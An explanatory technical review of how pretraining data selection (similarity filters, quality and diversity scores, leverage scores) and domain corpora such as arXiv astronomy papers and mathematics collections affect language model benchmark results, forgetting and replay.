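Moderate selection helped on the targeted tests and on LAMBADA, which was not a target. With stricter selection, the targeted tests stopped improving beyond 1 token in 16, and the LAMBADA score fell well below its starting point. Perplexity on web text rose at every step, from 13 to 20. OpenBookQA, another untargeted test, kept improving, from 19.8% to 24.6%. Its elementary science questions resemble the seed set. The gains from similarity selection therefore transferred mainly to tasks similar to the targeted ones.

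DAiSy uses the same embeddings differently, learning during training which directions in the embedding space predict that a page will lower the model's loss on the target. At 1 token in 64, this raised accuracy on the targeted tests to 63.1% and on LAMBADA to 37.6%, but the loss on web text was still 2.989. The embeddings held useful information that the distance to an average did not capture, but scoring pages better did not remove most of the harm from aiming at a narrow target.

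The average failed more clearly on multilingual text. Fan and Jaggi trained a small model on text selected from equal amounts of French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, using a seed set that combined test questions and good web pages. Keeping 1 token in 16 by similarity gave a corpus that was 48.0% Portuguese and 1.1% Chinese. The model's Portuguese improved steadily, but its other languages got much worse. It scored 27.1% on INCLUDE, a multilingual knowledge test, compared with 28.8% without selection.

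This is probably the effect from the two-dimensional example on a larger scale. Four of the six languages descend from Latin, so an average over all six should lie near those four and far from Chinese. Fan and Jaggi attribute the result to the varied collection and a weaker embedding model. DAiSy's learned score also skewed the mix when the team used only test questions as the target and left the languages in their natural proportions. About 80% of the text it chose was then Chinese, up from 50%, and the loss on the other five languages rose.

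A strict filter also runs out of new pages quickly when the subject is small. To simulate this, the two researchers limited the pool to 10 billion tokens while still training on 33.6 billion. The similarity filter kept selecting the same pages, mostly on science and academic topics. By about 20 billion tokens the model was overfitting, memorising those pages at the expense of other text, and it did not recover. Training on the whole pool without selection repeated each page three or four times and did no harm. The team ran every experiment only once, so small differences in these results mean little, but the changes in language mix and in loss on web text are large.

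### Quality scores against diversity

Developers also often rank pages by a quality score, which can narrow a corpus in the same way. The score usually comes from a classifier trained on good examples, so high-scoring pages resemble each other. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) embedded samples of FineWeb and found that the pages with the highest quality scores formed tighter clusters than the collection as a whole. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with high scores for educational value, is skewed towards science and technology, health, and history.

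The researchers tested the effect on long training runs. They divided FineWeb into 10,000 clusters by embedding and kept 500 at random, about 500 billion tokens, whose pages overlap in content more than usual. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, drawn either from all of this text or from the 20% with the highest quality scores. The model trained on the high-scoring text improved faster at first, but the one trained on all the text performed better by the end.

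The researchers conclude that uniform text leaves a model with less to learn. Repetition could also explain the result. The first model had about 100 billion tokens of text, a fifth of 500 billion, so it probably saw that text about four times, while the second never repeated a page. The effect also depends on the pool. On the whole of FineWeb, where neither corpus ran out, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu still led after 400 billion tokens, averaging 46.8 on twelve tests against 44.9 for unfiltered FineWeb.

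Selecting pages for variety alone gave worse results than no selection. When the team removed pages too close to others in the embedding space, the average fell to 43.8. A page of addresses or advertising can be unlike everything else in the collection, so a measure of variety may rank it above another good explanation of fractions. The best corpus, which averaged 48.1, was selected for both quality and variety. The team first discarded the 40–50% of pages with the lowest quality, then gave equal weight to the quality of the selected pages and to how little they resembled one another.

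*Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity with gradients instead of embeddings. A text's gradient records how training on it would change the model's parameters, so texts with similar gradients teach the model similar things. The paper uses the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct gradient directions in a set of texts. Identical texts score 1, and ten texts with gradients at right angles to each other score 10. The textbook page at 0° and the forum answer at 80° score 1.97, while two textbook pages 10° apart score 1.05.

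They trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from either FineWeb or DCLM, a more heavily filtered web corpus. The table gives average scores on ten tests. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb | FineWeb without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 | 44.3 |
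| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 | 44.6 |

On FineWeb, selecting for quality alone did worse than random selection only because of BoolQ, where the score dropped from 64.1 to 49.5. On the other nine tests, quality selection beat random selection by 1.1 points. The combination came first in every column, although on DCLM its pages had a lower average quality score than those selected for quality alone (2.95 against 3.18). The paper's table has no error margins, and gaps of a few tenths may be due to chance.

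Embeddings were a poor basis for this kind of selection. However carefully the team chose the pages, the diversity of embeddings hardly rose, while the diversity of gradients rose a great deal. Selecting for varied embeddings also favoured shorter documents, which averaged 827 tokens against 1,230 for a random sample. Fan and colleagues saw the same preference and suggest that it arises because a document's embedding averages over all its tokens, so long documents tend to look more alike than short ones.

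### Leverage scores

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, build a varied corpus step by step. At each step they score the remaining pages by how much they would add to those already chosen:

score(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX / n + λI)⁻¹ z

In this formula, z is the embedding of a candidate page, X contains the embeddings of the n pages already chosen, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The inverse matrix divides each component of z by how common that direction is among the chosen pages. Suppose the chosen pages are nine textbook pages with embeddings at 0° and one forum answer at 80°. Another textbook page at 0° scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and another forum answer at 80° scores 1/0.1, or 10, so the method picks the forum answer.

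The off-topic page at 40° scores 4.7, more than another textbook page. A page in a direction that no chosen page shares would score higher still, whether it covered a neglected branch of mathematics or was spam. A developer can therefore use leverage scores to vary a collection that is already on topic, but not to filter by domain.

Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens chosen from Common Crawl. When they kept 40% of the pages, the models averaged 48.9 on seven language tests if the pages were selected by leverage scores and 47.7 if they were selected at random. DSIR, which resampled pages to match Wikipedia and books, reached only 44.8. The researchers found that its selection had narrowed to text like those two sources. The target limits the range of text that resampling selects. A fastText quality filter did best, with 50.2.

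The ranking changed when Ma and colleagues measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode computer programs, where fewer is better. The model trained on leverage-selected web text needed 2.56, the quality-filtered model 2.67, and the model trained on random text 2.73. Quality filtering still beat random selection, but it appears to have dropped many pages that contain code. When a dedicated code collection made up 30% of the training mix, the gap narrowed to 0.62 for leverage selection against 0.64 for quality filtering. The quality-filtered model kept its lead on the language tests, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss on code.

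Variety in embeddings is not enough either. In their experiment with the limited pool, Fan and Jaggi added a penalty for pages that resembled others in the same training batch, which raised the share of the pool used in training to 60%. A penalty for repeated pages raised it to 80%. Neither penalty improved the loss on the targeted tests. Penalties based on gradients did, although they raised the share by only about 10 percentage points.

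### Similarity selection for fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, developers pick a few thousand examples from a large pool using a small set of queries from the target task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates how examples are represented from how they are selected once scored, two choices that most comparisons mix together, and varies each across several datasets, models and candidate pools. Closeness to the queries consistently predicted the tuned model's performance only with gradient-based representations. The best results on average came from pairing gradients with round-robin selection, which gives each query in turn its best remaining match. Each query gets its own share of the data, so a majority type cannot fill the list. The advantage appeared when few examples were selected and shrank as the number grew.

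*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a more favourable result for embeddings. It first reduces their redundancy, for example by whitening, which rescales the space so that a few common directions do not dominate every comparison. A 16-billion-parameter model tuned on 3.5% of a pool of two million examples, selected this way, did 0.71% better on average over four benchmarks than when tuned on the whole pool.

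A fair test of a similarity filter needs a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Beating the full pool does not prove that the filter chose well, because a random sample may do nearly as well as the filtered text. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five methods that select examples by difficulty instead of similarity. Models trained on half the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, and random selection was often the best method.

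## Models trained on arXiv abstracts and papers

A developer can collect astronomy text from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their papers, without searching the web. The archive files each paper under a subject, so its astrophysics label, "astro-ph", serves as a domain marker. The label's precision is nearly perfect because authors choose it for their own papers, but its coverage is poor because it finds only research papers. Keeping only the abstracts narrows the corpus further. Mathematics corpora also draw on arXiv, but the effect of such text is easier to follow in astronomy, where researchers have tested a series of models on much the same exam.

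### Lower perplexity on abstracts

To make AstroLLaMA, Nguyen and colleagues collected the abstracts of 326,238 astro-ph papers from April 1992 to July 2023. These contain about 95 million tokens, and the median abstract has 291. The team set aside a fifth for testing and used the other 77 million tokens to continue pretraining Llama 2 7B, a general model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Meta had pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens, about 26,000 times as many.

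After nearly three passes over the abstracts, the model's perplexity on them had fallen from about 10 to 6.55. These figures are calculated from the training loss, so some of the fall may be due to the model memorising the abstracts.

Perplexity can fall this much without the model learning any astronomy. Suppose one token in ten carries a fact and has a loss of 5.0, while the other nine are ordinary wording with a loss of 2.0 each. The average loss is 2.3, a perplexity of 10. If training cuts the loss on ordinary wording to 1.53 and leaves the loss on facts unchanged, the average drops to 1.88 and the perplexity to 6.5.

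In one example from the AstroLLaMA paper, three models continue the opening of an abstract about the Magellanic Stream, a ribbon of gas that trails two small galaxies near the Milky Way. The real abstract reports 13 distant red giant stars that belong to the stream. The researchers considered AstroLLaMA's continuation the best of the three. It mentions a suitable star catalogue and a sensible order of steps for selecting stars, then reports 46,000 candidate stars and a new "Southeastern Stream", abbreviated as ESS in one sentence and SES in the next. The researchers acknowledge that the model tends to invent numbers, and suggest that the cause is training for low perplexity rather than accuracy.

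### What an abstract leaves out

An abstract states a problem, names a method in a phrase and gives the result. It seldom defines its terms, because its readers know them. The abstract on the Magellanic Stream describes the stars as "[α/Fe]-deficient" without explaining that this compares elements such as oxygen and magnesium with iron. It also says that their angular momentum matches that of the two galaxies, but not how to calculate angular momentum from a star's position and velocity. The derivations, tables and error estimates are in the body of the paper. Questions with worked answers are mostly in textbooks, which the astro-ph label does not cover, so reweighting the kept text cannot recover them.

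The team narrowed the text a little more when preparing it. They joined the abstracts end to end and cut the result into pieces of 512 tokens, so a typical piece held parts of two or three unrelated abstracts. The model was never trained on an argument longer than a few hundred words.

### An exam with 4,425 questions

AstroLLaMA was first released without a test of its knowledge. Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AstroMLab 2*, using an exam that some of them had helped to build earlier that year. A language model had written five questions from each of 885 articles in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, a journal whose articles each survey a subfield. Each question has four options of equal length and is as difficult as those in the general exams of American doctoral programmes. One question asks for the likely initial mass of the stars that become planetary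 nebulae, the glowing shells of gas that some dying stars shed. The answer, 1.0 to 1.5 times the Sun's mass, is the kind of background fact that abstracts leave out because readers are expected to know it.

A model with only pretraining cannot follow instructions, so the team gave it two solved questions, then the test question followed by "Answer:", and recorded the letter to which it assigned the highest probability. The original Llama 2 7B got 51.3% of the questions right and AstroLLaMA got 43.5%.

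Guessing alone would score 25%, so the loss is larger than it looks. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction that assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses at random:

known = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

With k = 4 answer options, the share of questions that the model could answer without guessing fell from 35% to 25%.

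Pan and colleagues then varied the training text and the model size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models took the test in two forms: picking a letter, as above, and answering in a conversation with an explanation. In the rows without added text, the fine-tuned model is Meta's own chat version.

| Starting model | Added astronomy text | Before fine-tuning | After, letter only | After, in conversation |
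|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 51.3 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Abstracts | 43.5 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Abstracts, introductions, conclusions | 44.3 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Abstracts, introductions, conclusions | 71.9 | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Summaries of whole papers | 72.3 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 73.9 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
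| Llama 2 70B | Abstracts, introductions, conclusions | 76.0 | 75.4 | 64.7 |

With 4,425 questions, chance can move a score by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points either way. Adding introductions and conclusions to the abstracts therefore made no measurable difference to the 7B model before fine-tuning, and the three 8B models scored about the same. The 70B model's gain of 2.1 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

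The summaries give the best comparison between kinds of text. The researchers converted the papers' PDF files to text, then had two small language models condense each paper to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, so that the total was about the same as for the abstracts, introductions and conclusions. The two 8B models scored the same before fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, the one trained on summaries scored 69.0% in conversation and the other 61.8%. The summaries cover the middle of each paper, where the methods and detailed results are. But they were also cleaner than the text extracted from the papers' LaTeX files, in which the team had found faults, so the higher score may not be due to broader coverage.

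Pan and colleagues also report, as a preliminary result, that training the 8B model on the full text of the astro-ph papers did not raise its score, while adding curated astronomy writing from outside arXiv did.

### AstroSage

That work produced AstroSage 8B. De Haan and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on about 250,000 full papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks. These total 3.3 billion tokens, 43 times as many as AstroLLaMA's training text. The team left out the *Annual Review* articles the exam was based on, so the model could not simply rely on having memorised them.

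The researchers cleaned the text by removing the 2% of paragraphs with the highest perplexity. Most of these were probably damaged in the conversion from PDF, but the researchers note that tables also have high perplexity, so the filter likely removed some sound data too.

Next, the team had a language model write more than 11 million questions and answers from the papers. These pairs supplied the questions that papers lack. A language model rated each pair for correctness, relevance, overall quality and whether it made sense without the paper, and the team kept the 8.8 million with perfect marks. They also mixed in general conversations, keeping only entries in which at least 70% of the characters were letters or digits. This rule would tend to discard formulas and code. Finally, they averaged the model's parameters with those of Meta's chat version, with a weight of three-quarters on their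 own.

AstroSage 8B scored 80.9% on the exam, up from 72.9% for the model it started from. Two astronomers on the team scored about 68% on about a hundred of the questions each, working without references and taking around 30 seconds per question.

To find out why the averaging step raised the score, the researchers took the model as it was before averaging and trained it on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same answer format. It then scored almost as well as the averaged model, so averaging had improved the model's ability to answer in the required format without adding astronomy knowledge. The finished model also could not reliably give the first author for an arXiv number, even though its training data included questions about who wrote which paper.

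For the larger AstroSage, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *AstroMLab 4*, started from Llama 3.1 70B and added replay to the continued pretraining. The fine-tuning data now included many examples of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, science and code. They also removed exam questions that only a reader of one particular article could answer, which left 3,846. Scores on this set are higher for nearly every model, so they are comparable only with each other:

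| Size | Llama 3.1 | AstroSage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 75.7% | 81.9% | 6.2 |
| 70B | 82.5% | 89.0% | 6.5 |

The larger model finished level with flagship general models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2, which scored 89.4%.

### Why AstroLLaMA lost ground

It is tempting to put AstroLLaMA's failure and AstroSage's success down to the text. But the two projects differed in almost everything else as well:

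| | AstroLLaMA | AstroSage 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Continued pretraining | 77 million tokens of abstracts | 3.3 billion tokens of papers, encyclopedia articles and textbooks |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| Question-answer pairs | None | 8.8 million |
| Change in exam score | −7.8 points | +8.0 points |

Weak fine-tuning is the easiest rival explanation to rule out, because AstroLLaMA scored 43.5% before any fine-tuning. It does explain the later versions' poor results in conversation, since they received only about 30,000 fine-tuning examples, a third of them about astronomy. The 70B model beat its chat counterpart when it only had to pick a letter (75.4% against 71.4%) but did worse in conversation (64.7% against 70.7%), because it had kept the knowledge but become worse at following instructions.

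Too little data can explain a lack of improvement more easily than a loss of 8 points. Seventy-seven million tokens are too few to teach a model much astronomy, but they would also do little damage if training changed the model only slightly. Training on more astronomy text, in the form of complete papers, did not help the 8B model, though it may have had less to gain because Meta had probably included many of the same papers in its pretraining data.

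The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. AstroLLaMA's peak rate was 15 times the 0.00002 that Pan and colleagues used for their own models. AstroSage 8B succeeded with half of AstroLLaMA's rate, but going by the reported batch sizes, it averaged each update over tens of millions of tokens, compared with tens of thousands for AstroLLaMA. Averaging over less text makes updates noisier, and large, noisy updates can overwrite what a model has learned. The comparison is inexact because AstroLLaMA was trained with LoRA, which applies the rate to a small set of added parameters. LoRA itself may have done some of the harm, as it did to two models in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation*.

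The starting model may matter too. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yıldız and colleagues in which most models kept improving through continued pretraining and only Llama 2 models got worse. AstroLLaMA fits that pattern, but the 70B version improved even though it is also a Llama 2 model.

Retraining the 7B model on the same abstracts with a lower learning rate would separate these causes, but no one has done it. On current evidence, the narrowness of abstracts probably explains why the model learned so little about astronomy, while its small size and harsh training settings better explain why it lost what it already knew. An older experiment with abstracts supports the same conclusion.

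### Forgetting and replay

*LM-Pub-Quiz* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2024) trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on arXiv abstracts in stages. Each stage covered two subject areas, mostly in physics, with about 10,000 abstracts per area. After every stage, the study tested the model on everyday facts, such as a person's native language. By the fourth stage, the model's accuracy at filling in the missing word had fallen to 4.41% of its starting value. When the model only had to rank a short list of possible answers, accuracy fell to 38.58% of its starting value, where guessing would give about 10%.

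Much of the gap between the two figures comes from style. For the prompt "The native language of Marie Curie is", the retrained model predicted "considered", "discussed" and "presented", words that often follow "is" in an abstract. The correct answer may still have ranked above other languages. Requiring the exact word therefore overstates how many facts a model has lost, although the loss is large by either measure.

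In the same paper, GPT-2, another small model, recalled scientific facts significantly better after a single pass over 249 million tokens of abstracts at a learning rate of 0.00001. BERT had gone through up to 30 passes over each small batch of abstracts at five times that rate. Training on abstracts evidently does not always damage a model, though the gentler settings may not explain the whole difference in results, because GPT-2 and BERT are different types of model.

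Harmon and colleagues studied forgetting in more recent models, including versions of Qwen2.5 whose developers had continued pretraining on large collections of code or mathematics. They compared each model's answers before and after this training, question by question, because an average can hide large changes. For example, the 8B astronomy model trained on abstracts, introductions and conclusions scored 72.0% before that training and 71.9% after. It may have learned nothing and forgotten nothing, or it may have lost 300 correct answers and gained 296 others. The published averages are consistent with both.

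Forgetting was low to moderate across most kinds of knowledge, and there were few gains outside the subject. Models specialised in mathematics forgot significantly more than the others. Larger models forgot less, which agrees with the astronomy results. Some of the apparent forgetting was again a change of habit. For example, when asked who the president of the United States was, a model trained on code could answer and then go on to write code.

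Averaging the parameters of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with those of the model it came from made results worse. Averaging AstroSage's parameters with those of a chat model improved it, mainly by enabling it to answer in the right form.

Replay counters forgetting during training because an update that worsens the model's predictions on general text raises the loss, and later updates correct it. For AstroSage 70B, the team drew new random pages from FineWeb for each pass so that the model would not just memorise a fixed set.

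The researchers did not train a version of the 70B model without replay. The 8B model, which had no replay, gained 6.2 points on the astronomy exam, and the 70B model gained 6.5. The exam is a poor test of replay, which should mainly protect abilities outside astronomy. The 8B model may have needed that protection, since it scored below Meta's chat version on five of six general tests before the averaging step. The researchers point out that Meta's much larger fine-tuning effort could also explain those lower scores.

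### Problems that need a derivation

The astronomy exam mostly tests recall. De Haan and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering did not improve most scores, and they say current tests in the field give little information about deeper problem-solving.

A test published in September 2026 asks for solutions. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, collected 300 free-response problems from the American astronomy olympiad for the years 2017 to 2026, of which 204 need no picture. One asks for the radius of an "atom" in which only gravity holds an electron to a neutron, when the electron's angular momentum is ħ, the reduced Planck constant. A student sets the gravitational force equal to the force needed for a circular orbit, replaces the speed with ħ/(mr), and gets

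r = ħ² / (G M m²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the neutron's mass and m the electron's. The result is about 10²⁹ metres, larger than the observable universe. An abstract would report only that number, and the marks are for getting there.

GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0. These are the averages on the 204 problems:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
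| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.12 |
| AstroSage 8B | 0.10 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning | 0.02 |

AstroSage 8B beat its starting model by 8 points on the recall exam. Lama and colleagues also report a gain for it here, but they compare the model with Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, which can barely answer a question in prose. AstroSage 8B has no advantage over Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is a fairer comparison. Its 8.8 million question-answer pairs taught it facts that helped it choose among four options but did little to help it solve problems.

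AstroSage 70B scored 0.07 higher than the general model of the same size. With 204 problems, each score is uncertain by up to about 0.065 either way, so the lead could be due to chance. If it is real, the astronomy text may not be the cause, because the fine-tuning data also contained a lot of worked reasoning from other subjects. AstroLLaMA 3 8B's deficit of 0.04 could also be due to chance.

The choice of judge also matters for close comparisons. With GPT-5 as judge, AstroSage 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of its size, both scored 0.33. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.49 and AstroSage 70B scored 0.36. The gap between AstroSage 70B and GPT-5.5 is much too large for a change of judge to close, but it does not measure what specialisation can do, because GPT-5.5 is a newer and far stronger general model and nobody has given a model of that class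 the same astronomy training.

Similarity to the official solutions was a poor guide to correctness. AstroSage 70B had the highest BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in wording and meaning, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many problems, according to the judge. In a sample of wrong answers, the researchers found many that began with the right physical relation but were incomplete or had errors in the algebra or units.

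### The same papers in another form

Perplexity is still sometimes the main evidence of a scientific model's quality. Gupta (2026) trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model from scratch on 52 billion tokens from OpenWebMath and the LaTeX source of arXiv papers in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. The model reached a perplexity of about 4.2 on held-out scientific text, which can't be compared with AstroLLaMA's 6.55 because the two models split text into tokens differently and were tested on different material. Gupta notes that perplexity does not show whether the model's reasoning or proofs are correct, and that the model does not follow instructions without further training.

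Two of the project's choices also limited the training data. An early language check rejected valid papers because they had so many symbols, a problem Wang and colleagues had already met with MathPile. Although the model can process 4,096 tokens at once, the training pieces were only 768 tokens long, so a theorem and the end of a long proof rarely appeared together.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, changed the form of the papers but kept their content. A language model read each of 1.8 million arXiv papers and wrote material that a finished paper leaves out: a request to write it, an overall plan, and some thinking before each section about what it has to establish. The sections stayed word for word, and the abstract came last. This increased the text from 30 billion tokens to as many as 60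 billion. The researchers repeated the process with three versions of Qwen3.5, which have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 7B on 50 billion tokens, 30 billion from the papers and 20 billion from FineWeb-Edu as replay. One run used the rewritten papers from each of the three versions, one used the papers as plain text, and one used only FineWeb-Edu. Every model in a comparison then received the same fine-tuning. The table gives the average score on four writing tests, the score on Qasper (questions about research papers), and the final training loss.

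| Text for continued pretraining | Writing | Qasper | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90 | 39.82 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 51.08 | – | 1.953 |
| Plain papers | 52.12 | 35.89 | 1.422 |
| Papers rewritten by the 4B model | 54.34 | 38.45 | 1.453 |
| Papers rewritten by the 9B model | 53.48 | 39.96 | 1.416 |
| Papers rewritten by the 27B model | 53.59 | 43.01 | 1.374 |

Training on plain papers lowered the model's score on questions about papers by nearly 4 points and barely changed its writing. The experiment held learning rate, starting model, replay and fine-tuning fixed, so it is the strongest evidence in this section that the form of scientific text limits what a model learns from it. The models trained on rewritten papers did better despite having read fewer papers, since 30 billion tokens of rewritten papers contain only about half as much original text. The Qasper test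 set is small, and the team ran each setting once on a single starting model, so the gains of a point or less may be noise.

In the same experiment, continued pretraining on general text alone (FineWeb-Edu) lowered scores on all five reasoning tests, and the average fell from 46.32 to 44.30. The runs on rewritten papers averaged between 45.66 and 46.82.

Training loss would have been a bad way to choose among these corpora, because each loss was measured on that run's own training text and mostly reflects how predictable the text is. Among the paper mixtures, the papers rewritten by the 4B model had the highest loss and gave the best writing, while the 27B model's version had the lowest loss and gave the best Qasper score. FineWeb-Edu had by far the highest loss and the worst writing score of the five runs.

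## How different mathematics corpora carry over to different problems

The astronomy models differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of their success or failure came from the text. Mathematics offers cleaner evidence because several teams have changed only the corpus while keeping the model fixed. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used small models, and leading models have now largely solved the tests in them. They still show which kinds of text helped with which kinds of problem, and teams have since repeated some of the comparisons with far more text.

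Swapping one corpus for another usually changes the size, genre and mathematical level of the training data, and sometimes its language, so a higher score can come from any of these changes.

### One model, many sources

Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B on each part of MathPile separately. They also tried a sample of OpenWebMath and two sets of exercises, AMPS and DM-Mathematics, which consist mostly of problems that programs generated from templates. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

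| Training text | Tokens of training (billions) | GSM8K | MATH | SAT mathematics | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.38 | 10.08 | 47.27 | 23.51 |
| Textbooks | 0.56 | 48.97 | 12.10 | 56.36 | 30.38 |
| Wikipedia | 0.18 | 49.96 | 9.96 | 53.63 | 28.97 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.87 | 43.06 | 11.66 | 47.27 | 27.67 |
| Common Crawl pages | 1.83 | 45.56 | 9.88 | 50.45 | 25.79 |
| These four together | 4 | 49.88 | 11.70 | 43.18 | 23.24 |
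| arXiv papers | 0.38 | 47.91 | 7.50 | 42.72 | 18.05 |
| OpenWebMath sample | 0.59 | 43.21 | 7.86 | 47.72 | 21.80 |
| AMPS | 1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 3.18 | 10.99 |
| DM-Mathematics | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chance can move a score by about 2.7 points either way on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, by about 0.8 on MATH, and by 6 to 7 on the SAT set, which has only 220 questions.

Textbooks were the only source that raised the score on all six of the team's tests. At most 874 of the 3,979 documents in this source are real textbooks and lecture notes, and a language model wrote the rest. The real books are much longer, though, so they may still supply most of the tokens. Some of them contain problems from the American school competitions that supplied part of MATH. The team removed lines that matched test questions exactly, but training on similar problems may have helped, particularly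 on MATH.

Training on Stack Exchange raised scores on MATH and lowered them on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the site's users rarely ask about basic arithmetic. If so, the level of the mathematics in a corpus matters separately from its genre, since forum answers explain their steps much as textbooks do.

Training on arXiv papers left the model's GSM8K score unchanged and lowered its MATH score from 10.08% to 7.50%, or about 130 fewer correct answers out of 5,000. Its 18.05% on MathQA is no better than guessing, since each question has five options. The team attributes these results to the gap between the knowledge in research papers and the knowledge the tests require.

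The runs differed in length as well as genre. The model trained on ten times as many tokens of Common Crawl as of Wikipedia. The arXiv run was also short. At three passes, its 0.38 billion tokens correspond to about 5,000 papers, or 1.5% of the papers in MathPile. The team cut the text into pieces of 4,096 tokens, and the average paper has about 24,000, so most pieces began in the middle of an argument.

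### The collapse after template problems

The model trained on DM-Mathematics scored about zero on MathQA, where guessing among the options would score about 20%. It must therefore have stopped giving answers in a form that the test could recognise. After 5 billion tokens of short questions in the same few formats, it probably continued every prompt in those formats. The near-zero scores show the harm of monotonous text, but they don't measure how much mathematics the model still knew.

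Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the cause, describing the two problem sets as narrow and monotonous and noting that such data generally works better combined with broader text. DM-Mathematics also had the longest run, so the experiment can't show whether a tenth of that amount would have done the same damage.

How large a share of problems a corpus can bear is a question that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied in a toy world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Each pair of an entity and a relation leads to one entity, which gives 512 facts to learn. Some training examples supply a single fact. Others are worked chains that apply several relations in a row and write down every intermediate result. A fixed part of the facts never appears in any chain, and the test consists of chains that need at least one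 of those facts. The model minimises

loss = β × (loss on single facts) + (1 − β) × (average loss per step of the chains)

where β is the weight on single facts. Mixtures beat both extremes. A model that saw only chains never met some of the facts, and a model that saw only facts had no practice in combining them. The best β generally rose as the chains grew longer, because a long chain uses up more of the training budget. It also rose as the chains covered more of the facts.

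The same team then used real mathematical text, splitting a fixed number of training tokens between FineMath web pages and worked reasoning from MathLake. The best mixture again depended on how complex the reasoning was and how much the reasoning data covered.

Problems with solutions make up 46% of the corpus for Limite 1B, and Prignano and colleagues varied the rest of the text. The synthetic documents imitate textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. A language model rewrote about 40% of the web portion, so web pages in their original wording are only about a fifth of the corpus.

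### Size and repetition

Shao and colleagues compared whole corpora instead of single sources. They continued pretraining a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of four corpora for 150 billion tokens. One of these, Proof-Pile-2, combines OpenWebMath with arXiv papers and mathematical code. CMATH is a set of Chinese primary-school problems.

| Corpus | Size (billions of tokens) | Average passes | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
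|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The scores rise with corpus size, but every run had the same length, so models trained on smaller corpora also repeated their data more often. By the end, the model trained on MathPile had read nearly all of it 17 times. Models trained on the small corpora reportedly soon stopped improving.

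Repeating training data is not always harmful. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the FineMath pages that score 4 or more, which total about 10 billion tokens. After one pass, the model solved 17.6% of MATH problems and 46.9% of GSM8K. After 40 billion tokens, roughly four passes, it solved 22.6% and 52.3%, though its MATH score had stopped improving by 30 billion. Two corpora can therefore differ by several points just because one model trained for longer, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between the sources in Wang and colleagues' table.

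Repetition can't explain why MathPile did so badly. Training made 17 passes over it, but 11 passes over OpenWebMath still quadrupled the GSM8K score. The more likely cause is the genre and level of the text, since arXiv papers make up more than 85% of MathPile, while much of OpenWebMath comes from forums and homework sites.

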